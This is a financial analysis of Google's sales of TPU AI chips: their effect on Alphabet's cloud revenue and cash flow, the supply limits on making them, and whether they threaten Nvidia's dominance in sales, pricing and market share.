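Cloud revenue grew 103 percent. The release called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to this growth but gave no figure. That matters because one-off sales could hide a slowdown in the rental business. In the previous quarter, Google Cloud as a whole grew 82 percent. If TPU systems brought in more than about $3 billion, the rest of Google Cloud grew more slowly than that. The rest grew 96 percent if TPU systems brought in $1 billion, and 70 percent if they brought in $5 billion.

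Google's executives have only hinted at the amount. In September, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Google's business selling AI chips was twice as large as a cloud rival's, according to IEEE ComSoc. In October he called growth without TPU sales "very, very strong". Ashkenazi had been more specific in July, when she said growth had accelerated even without them. Investors could not tell from Kurian's answer whether the rental business was still speeding up, though he may just have chosen different words.

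The new hardware business has not visibly hurt profitability. Google Cloud kept about 36 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income, up from 24 cents a year earlier and slightly more than in the second quarter. Ashkenazi has declined to give a margin for TPUs alone.

Cash flow was the weaker part of Alphabet's results. Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow by 21 percent, so free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Rijo reports that the company issued $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares. To reach its 2026 capital spending forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year.

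TPU sales probably made Alphabet's cash position slightly worse for now. Its inventory, the goods it holds for sale, rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The release did not give a reason, but Ashkenazi said in July that Google builds TPU systems before it can deliver them and receive the revenue. Inventory growth used $3.2 billion of cash in the third quarter. Without it, free cash flow would still have been about −$5.8 billion, so Google's spending on its own data centers was a much bigger cause of the negative cash flow.

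Alphabet's shares fell nearly 12 percent the next day. Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that revenue, adjusted earnings per share and free cash flow all missed Wall Street's forecasts, and that capital spending was set to rise further. Parekh writes that investors focused on the spending and the negative cash flow. The fall should therefore not be read as investors' judgment of TPU sales.

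### Selling a $10 billion system or leasing it

An example shows why a company in Google's position might prefer to sell its chips rather than lease them. Suppose a TPU system costs Google $6 billion to build and is worthless after five years. A customer can buy it for $10 billion or lease it for those five years at $2.6 billion a year. In both cases the customer provides the building and the electricity. The figures are invented and leave out interest and tax.

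| | Sale | Five-year lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in year 1 | $10 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Revenue in years 2 to 5 | Nothing | $2.6 billion a year |
| Total revenue | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Google's total profit | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Google's cash after year 1 | $4 billion ahead | $3.4 billion behind |
| When Google recovers its $6 billion | On delivery | During year 3 |
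| Who finances the hardware | The buyer and its lenders | Google |

The lease brings in $3 billion more, but Google receives the money over five years. If the customer pays at the end of each year, the lease works like a $10 billion loan from Google at about 9.4 percent interest. If Google can borrow at 5 percent, it earns more by leasing, provided the customer keeps paying. Selling is better if Google can earn more than 9.4 percent by investing the money elsewhere, such as in data centers for Gemini, or if it doubts that the customer will keep paying for all five years.

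Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked on the April call how Google priced the TPUs it sells, given the high returns it could earn by using them for cloud customers over several years. Pichai did not explain the pricing. He said that Google looks at the return on its capital and sells hardware directly only where that makes sense.

In the example, the sale also adds $10 billion of revenue in one quarter and nothing afterwards. This is why Ashkenazi warned that TPU revenue would fluctuate. An investor who assumed that the same amount would arrive every quarter would overestimate the year's revenue by $30 billion.

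Google's deals do not always transfer all of the risk. Google sells TPUs to Crux AI, for example, but remains a part-owner. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found a $16.8 billion contract with Crux in Alphabet's quarterly filing. If that pays for all of Crux's first 500 megawatts, the price is about $34 million per megawatt, somewhat above the $26 million implied by Nowak's forecast for 2027.

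The same filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees that Google has given for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Under some of these, Google must pay the owner of a data center if the tenant does not. The total is not specific to TPUs, but such guarantees make it easier for a young company to lease a data center for the chips. They also expose Google to losses years after a sale if the customer fails. Guarantees don't count as capital spending, so investors who look only at the $51.4 billion will miss this risk.

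### What limits the number of TPUs

Google could avoid the choice between Gemini and its customers if it could simply make more TPUs. But it does not own the factories, and every chip depends on several suppliers:

1. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produces the processor on a silicon wafer.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.
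3. In a step called advanced packaging, the processor and the memory go side by side on a base with very fine wiring, because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry enough connections between them. TSMC does much of this work too.
4. Other manufacturers put the packaged chips onto boards and into racks, with cooling, host computers and optical links.

The scarcest input limits how many TPUs Google can make. If Google had processors for four million TPUs, memory for three million and packaging capacity for two million, it could make only two million. Nvidia and AMD need the same kinds of manufacturing, memory and packaging, so they compete with Google for all three.

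Newer TPUs can make a memory shortage worse. A TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and an Ironwood chip has 192, so the memory needed for three million Ironwood chips would supply only two million 8i chips. Each 8i can do more work, but Google has fewer chips to divide between Gemini and its customers.

Chip factories take years to build, so large buyers have to reserve capacity long before they need it. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Rijo. These cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so the total doesn't show how many TPUs Google has ordered.

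**Broadcom and MediaTek** are design partners without advanced chip factories. Broadcom helps turn Google's design into a chip that TSMC can manufacture, and supplies the circuits that move data quickly between chips. The Information reported in March 2025 that Google planned to work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, on a later TPU, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip and had a close relationship with TSMC. A second partner gives Google more bargaining power with Broadcom and may help Google get production slots. It cannot make up for a shortage of memory or packaging, because both partners' chips need them.

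Google does not publish how many TPUs it makes, and most of the available estimates are for sales. Nowak's forecast for 2027 is 3.2 gigawatts, worth $84 billion, which equals at most 3.2 million chips if each needs at least a kilowatt. That excludes the TPUs Google would keep for itself. The $84 billion is about 70 percent of what Google seems likely to spend on servers in 2026. So if Nowak is right, outside buyers will take a large share of production within a year.

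Parekh includes a chart with an even larger figure, one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. That would be 64 percent more than Nowak's figure for 2027, and more than Google Cloud's entire revenue at its current rate of about $123 billion a year. At Nowak's price per megawatt, sales of that size would require about 5.3 gigawatts of systems. Parekh does not name the analyst or explain the method. It is also unclear whether the total includes the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom. Those could add many billions of dollars in sales, but not all of that money would go to Google.

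The estimate is therefore best treated as a guess that assumes demand, production and prices all hold up for two more years. Google's backlog of signed contracts is firmer evidence of demand. Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, but most of the cloud part is ordinary cloud contracts, and Google still has to build much of what it has promised.

### Do the reasons for selling hold up?

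Pichai said in April that selling TPUs gives Google "economies of scale" and helps it invest in the next generation. Google may save on design, because a chip costs about the same to design however many Google makes. If a new TPU costs $2 billion to design, that is $1,000 per chip when Google makes two million and $500 when it makes four million. But Nowak's forecast implies a price of around $26,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the system, so the $500 saving is only about 2 percent of the price.

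Larger orders probably help Google more with its suppliers. A memory maker or TSMC has more reason to expand for a customer that will take twice as many chips, and Google can promise larger orders if outsiders will buy some of them. Google also takes less risk, because other companies could take the rest if Gemini needed fewer chips than planned. Until the suppliers expand, though, orders for Meta or Anthropic may compete with Google's own for the same memory and could raise its price.

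**Wider software support** is a good reason to let outsiders use TPUs, but a weaker reason to sell them, because Google could get most of the benefits by renting. When more companies use the chips, more engineers learn to program them, report faults and adapt new models. Selling adds customers who insist on having the hardware in their own buildings. Kurian said in October that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, who generally start in Google's cloud, and that he expected many to move on to buying systems. Renting and selling may therefore help each other, although a customer that buys a system may rent less.

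**Income from rivals' growth** is the most convincing reason. If companies switch from Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses their business but recovers some of the revenue, because Anthropic pays for TPUs and Google owns part of Anthropic. Parekh notes that OpenAI announced in October that its models would be available on Google Cloud, where Google can also earn money from customers who prefer them to Gemini.

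But this income protects Google if its rivals do better than it does, but not if the whole industry does badly. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google Cloud equal about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. If spending on AI fell sharply, Gemini and Anthropic would probably both suffer, and Google could lose its own sales and Anthropic's payments at the same time.

Critics can reply that Google is strengthening the companies most likely to take customers from Gemini, Search and, in Meta's case, Google's advertising business. This objection is serious during a shortage, because a rival that Google refused to supply might have to train a smaller model or turn customers away. If chips were plentiful, the rival could buy from Nvidia instead, and Google would only lose the sale.

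If Google refused to sell TPUs to its rivals, the effect on them would depend on what happened to the memory and packaging those chips would have used. If another chip company bought the memory and packaging and sold the finished chips to the same rivals, the rivals would have about as much computing power as before, and Google would have given up the profit without gaining an advantage. If Google used the memory and packaging to make more chips for Gemini, it would gain an advantage, but only if it had somewhere to run those chips.

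Google makes $4 billion by selling the $10 billion system. Suppose the rival uses it to win $20 billion of business, and Google would have kept 40 percent of any of that business it won as profit. If half of the business would otherwise have gone to Gemini, Google loses $4 billion, the same amount it made on the sale. Half seems too high, because several strong AI companies are competing and many of those customers would have gone to another rival or bought nothing. But this comparison leaves out longer-term harm. A rival that uses the system to build a much better model could keep winning Gemini's customers long after the chips are obsolete.

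There is little evidence so far that the sales have set Gemini back. Pichai acknowledged in July that Google needed to improve at agentic coding, in which AI carries out long programming tasks by itself. But Google had delivered only a few TPU systems by then, so the sales can hardly have caused the problem. Google was already training Gemini 4, its most ambitious model to date, and released the first versions that autumn.

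Google has already sold systems that it expects to deliver mostly in 2027. By then it should also have many more data centers of its own. If Google sold the chips because it lacked space for them, that reason will be weaker just as the largest shipments go to its rivals. Google will still have to honor the contracts, even if it could use the chips for Gemini.

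## Do TPU sales threaten Nvidia's dominance?

By the end of 2026, TPU sales had done no visible damage to Nvidia. In the year after Meta's talks with Google became public, Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled and its profit margin rose slightly. But Tom's Hardware claimed in its headline only that TPUs threaten Nvidia's dominance, and these results don't rule out later losses. Nvidia's prices are probably more at risk than its customer list, because it could keep most of its customers and still have to charge them less.

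### Three ways to measure dominance

Dominance can mean a large share of sales, a large share of the computing power in use, or the power to charge high prices.

Nvidia looks strongest in **sales**. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The data-center figure includes networking equipment. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, computing products have made up 80 to 85 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in recent years, so they probably brought in $86 billion to $91 billion that quarter. Alphabet doesn't publish its TPU sales, but even if they reached $5 billion in its third quarter, Nvidia's computing revenue was at least 17 times as much.

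Nvidia's share of all accelerator sales is harder to work out, partly because some of its biggest rivals are also its customers. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center, nobody records a sale, so measuring by share of sales overstates Nvidia's dominance.

**Installed computing power** includes the TPUs that Google uses itself. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's total. These estimates count chips by owner rather than by designer, so they do not give Nvidia's exact share. But if Google, the largest owner, relies so heavily on TPUs, Nvidia's share of installed computing power is probably well below its share of sales. The estimates are also approximate because they combine company disclosures with analysts' figures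 and press reports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

A company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after it pays to make its products, reflects its pricing power. Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. At that margin, equipment that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to produce.

Nvidia expects a margin of only 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Nvidia is raising its prices, so the drop is not the first effect of cheaper TPUs, although a price cut of about 12 percent would lower the margin by the same amount. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress blamed the cost of memory. She expected the margin to recover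 to 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, as price increases took effect.

Nvidia's margin will be a better test of competition once chips are plentiful. A company losing customers to a cheaper rival would find it hard to raise prices, but almost any seller can raise them during a shortage.

TPUs may already be reducing Nvidia's profit on each chip, even without taking its customers, because they need the same high-bandwidth memory as GPUs. Kress said the AI building boom was itself causing much of the memory shortage. When Google orders more TPUs, it adds to the demand that is raising Nvidia's costs.

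### The argument that TPUs are a threat

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies other than Google can now buy TPUs.
2. TPUs do the same work for less money.
3. Customers can move their software to TPUs without rewriting it.
4. Google can supply TPUs in large numbers.
5. Therefore customers will buy TPUs instead of GPUs, and Nvidia will have to accept lower sales or lower prices.

Companies can buy TPUs, but Google expected to deliver most of its first orders in 2027. Nvidia's chips are much easier to get. Even Google's cloud offers them, and it was among the first to receive Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks.

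For large owners, Ironwood has a cost advantage over many of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Its advantage over Vera Rubin is uncertain, and customers who rent at Google's public prices may not save anything. The advantage also depends on Nvidia's prices. If Nvidia cut them by 20 percent, its gross margin would still be about 68 percent. A cut of that size would close some of the smaller gaps in the benchmarks, but not the largest.

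TPUs could hurt Nvidia more by forcing it to lower its prices for everyone than by taking orders from it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75 percent in fiscal 2028. Its three reported quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, so revenue the next year would be about $740 billion. A 20 percent price cut would reduce that by nearly $150 billion, whereas Morgan Stanley forecasts $84 billion for all TPU system sales in 2027.

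Software is less of a barrier to using TPUs than it was, at least for companies that use standard PyTorch or a popular open model. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's main protection has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves. If he is right, better PyTorch support for TPUs removes only part of that protection. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website whose most popular models Google used to test TorchTPU. That would give Nvidia some influence over how developers first run a new model, though they could move to another site if Nvidia made it harder to use TPUs.

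The weakest premise in the case that TPU sales threaten Nvidia is that Google can supply enough TPUs. They depend on the same kinds of memory, packaging and factories as Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has reserved a large amount of that supply. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Kerravala reports that its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Google has made large commitments too, but Alphabet's published total includes too many other things for a fair comparison.

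Even Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent in fiscal 2028, but that supply would allow only about 70 percent. Nvidia has since raised the lower figure to 75 percent.

This shortage also weakens the argument that TPU sales mean losses for Nvidia. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, a company that switches to TPUs leaves more GPUs for other buyers. Many buyers want both anyway. Amazon has its own Trainium chips, but its cloud business is installing two million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028.

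Some of Nvidia's figures are consistent with rival chips taking part of its growth. In the year to October 2026, its sales to hyperscalers, several of which design their own chips, grew about 71 percent, while its data-center sales to everyone else nearly tripled. But hyperscalers also rent GPUs from neoclouds, and Nvidia counts its sales to neoclouds in the second group. In the latest quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew faster than sales to the rest, by about 23 percent compared with 19 percent, which doesn't fit well with the idea that hyperscalers are abandoning Nvidia.

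### Google's 10 percent target and the stock market

Google had discussed aiming for 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue with its TPU business, according to Pardesi's Reuters account of The Information's November 2025 report on the Meta talks. Business Today's *New report claims Meta to spend billions on Google chips* (2025) attributes the idea to Google Cloud executives and says the 10 percent refers to Nvidia's annual data-center revenue. Neither account gives a deadline.

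Ten percent of Nvidia's revenue has roughly doubled since then, from $5.7 billion in the quarter before the report to $11.6 billion a year later. Google almost certainly did not sell that much. If TPU systems had brought in $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the rest of Google Cloud would have grown by only about 26 percent, and Thomas Kurian could hardly have called that "very, very strong". Sales of $3 billion to $5 billion fit his description better and would be roughly 3 to 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

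Google would be closer to the target if it counted rentals too. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google Cloud alone averages about $4 billion a quarter, most of it probably for TPUs.

Google's TPU sales could reach 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2027, even without rentals. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $84 billion would be about 11 percent of the revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for fiscal 2028. The comparison depends on both the estimate and the forecast being right, and they cover slightly different months.

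TPUs would be a bigger rival if measured by electrical power, because TPU systems seem to cost less per megawatt. Morgan Stanley forecasts sales of 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs. Nvidia says it can earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment. At that rate, its data-center sales in fiscal 2028 would amount to about 17 gigawatts, or more if it earns less per gigawatt. TPU sales would then be up to a fifth as large as Nvidia's. This comparison may leave out the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic will start receiving through Broadcom in 2027, and it would leave out all the TPUs Google keeps.

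Alphabet's shares rose and Nvidia's fell after news of the Meta talks, Business Today reported. This is weak evidence that TPU sales threaten Nvidia's dominance. Investors were reacting to an unconfirmed report about an unsigned deal, and a year later nobody had reported that Meta had bought any TPUs. Alphabet's shares had also been rising for months, Bloomberg Law noted, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from this story.

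Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to chips. According to Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026), revelations in November 2026 about an affair involving Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, took more than $700 billion off the company's market value. Huang resigned and Kress became interim chief executive. The loss was more than eight times the value of the TPU systems that Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell in 2027. Nvidia still reported record sales a few days later.

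### How Nvidia can lose share and still grow

Nvidia can lose market share and still grow quickly if total spending on accelerators rises fast enough. Suppose customers spend $100 billion on accelerators in one year and Nvidia gets 85 percent of it, or $85 billion. The next year they spend $200 billion, but rivals have improved and Nvidia's share falls to 70 percent. Nvidia's sales still rise 65 percent, to $140 billion, while its rivals' sales quadruple from $15 billion to $60 billion.

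The real market is growing almost as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new AI computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Kress expected capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63 percent. If spending on accelerators grew at that rate, a company's market share could fall from 85 percent to 52 percent without reducing its sales.

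Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth is higher than 63 percent. If both figures are right, and other customers' spending grows no faster than the hyperscalers', Nvidia would gain share in 2027 despite TPUs. But Nvidia's other customers have been growing very fast, so it could also meet its forecast while losing share among the hyperscalers.

Losing market share would hurt Nvidia much more if the market stopped growing. If spending stayed at $100 billion, a fall in Nvidia's share from 85 to 70 percent would cut its sales by 18 percent. The shortage would probably also end, so customers could bargain harder, and Nvidia might have to lower its prices while selling fewer chips. TPUs are therefore most dangerous to Nvidia if demand for AI slows, although Google's sales would suffer too.

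### What Nvidia says in reply

On the August call, an analyst asked Huang about customers designing their own chips. He replied that many such chips were "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service", whereas customers could use Nvidia's chips for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. He did not single out the TPU, and the description doesn't fit it well, because Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027.

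Huang's argument about flexibility was stronger. A company that owns GPUs can use them for nearly any kind of model, and if it no longer needs them, many other companies have software that will run on them. This makes GPUs easier to rent out, resell or use as security for a loan. Flexibility is an advantage for an owner who can't be sure what kind of AI will be popular in five years, and cost-per-token benchmarks do not measure it.

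Nvidia also argues that much of its business is out of reach for custom chips. Neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies account for nearly half of its data-center sales, and Huang said they need a complete system rather than individual chips. That argument became weaker when Google began selling complete TPU systems. Google and Nvidia are now approaching some of the same customers, such as trading firms. Kress named Hudson River Trading and Jane Street as users of Nvidia's equipment.

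### Paying to keep customers

Nvidia is also using its own money to support its customers. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It had also arranged for six investment firms, including Blackstone (Google's partner in Crux AI), to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. For some neoclouds, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else does, which makes lenders more willing to finance it. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any rent above a certain level.

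In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for supplies leaves about $150 billion.

The largest known example is a data center in Ohio that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $105 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The first phase has 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, enough for about 1.5 million GPUs. Nvidia says in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it will cover defined parts of the rent and power payments over 20 years, and part of any loss in the site's value. The guarantee takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030.

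In exchange, Nvidia will be the exclusive provider of AI computing equipment at the site. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy TPUs, but it will have to put them somewhere else. The deal protects Nvidia from TPUs in a way that a faster chip could not, because it reserves scarce building space and electricity.

Critics call such arrangements circular, because a seller that helps its customers pay may be creating demand that would not otherwise exist. Nvidia denies this and points out that OpenAI will pay the lease. Kress attributed the arrangements to AI developers growing faster than their credit allows, which is believable for companies so young. But Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI could not, and that would most likely happen when demand for AI was weak and a new tenant was hard to find. Google has a similar problem, because it has also given large guarantees for other companies' data centers.

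Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year to come from AI developers that Nvidia was supporting financially. On Nvidia's latest forecast, that would be about $185 billion, more than twice what Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn from TPU systems. This support makes Nvidia's sales weaker evidence that customers prefer its chips. The other three-quarters would come from companies that have good credit or are backed by a company that does.

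### OpenAI's $600 billion

Nvidia is more cautious than some reports, which suggest that OpenAI will spend $600 billion on Nvidia's equipment by 2030. Nvidia calls that amount an "opportunity" and puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts, which could grow to about 16 gigawatts if Nvidia extends the Ohio arrangement.

*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* links the $600 billion to the full 16 gigawatts. That makes sense because, at Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, 16 gigawatts would cost $640 billion and 12 gigawatts would cost $480 billion. So about a quarter of the $600 billion depends on an expansion that Nvidia has not yet decided on, and some of the rest is only planned.

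Nvidia's financial commitments involving OpenAI have been smaller than the figures first reported. In 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but the plan became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The Ohio guarantee was less than half of the $250 billion that Nvidia had reportedly considered.

OpenAI would also have to find the money. If it spent the $600 billion evenly over four years, it would pay Nvidia $150 billion a year. TechRepublic's *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* puts OpenAI's revenue at about $40 billion a year, so it would need to grow very quickly or borrow heavily. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of financing for the chips.

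Even the 12 gigawatts would be far more than any TPU purchase OpenAI has reportedly planned. OpenAI could buy a gigawatt or two of TPUs and remain mainly an Nvidia customer until 2030. But if OpenAI cannot afford everything it has planned, cheaper chips will become more attractive, and Nvidia's expansion in Ohio is one of the things OpenAI could do without.

### The other challengers

TPUs are only one of several alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs, and not always the largest.

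| Challenger | Who can use it? | Main difficulty for Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's TPUs | Google, its cloud customers and a growing number of buyers and lessees | Proven in training large models, and often cheaper for an owner |
| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon and its cloud customers | One of Nvidia's biggest customers can move some of its work to its own chips |
| AMD's GPUs | Any company that can get them | They are the most direct replacement for Nvidia's |
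| Custom chips developed with Broadcom | Usually the company that ordered them | Large customers can design a chip for exactly the work they do |

**AMD** competes with Nvidia most directly, because it sells GPUs to anyone and does not run a cloud or develop AI models that rival its customers' leading ones. Its agreement with Meta covers far more power than all of Meta's known TPU deals combined. Its weakness has been software, which lags behind Nvidia's when a new model comes out.

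Amazon is in much the same position as Google was before 2026. It designs chips for its own data centers and rents them out, and it also buys GPUs for customers who want them. Its new PyTorch software, TorchNeuron, should make its Trainium chips easier to adopt.

Broadcom develops custom chips with Google, Meta and OpenAI. The analyst who questioned Huang in August mentioned OpenAI's claim that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. A custom chip can leave out everything its owner doesn't need, but the owner has to use a very large number of them to recover the design cost. Only a handful of companies can do that, but they are among Nvidia's largest customers.

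These challengers take business from one another as well as from Nvidia. A company that wants a second supplier to improve its bargaining position may be satisfied with AMD and never try a TPU. Together, however, the challengers could reduce Nvidia's share considerably even if none of them looked like a serious rival. If four of them each won 7 percent of the market, Nvidia would be left with at most 72 percent.

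Nvidia's clearest loss so far is in China and has little to do with TPU sales. US export rules restrict Nvidia's sales there, and Huawei offers its own accelerators. Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth already assumes no revenue from selling AI data-center chips in China.
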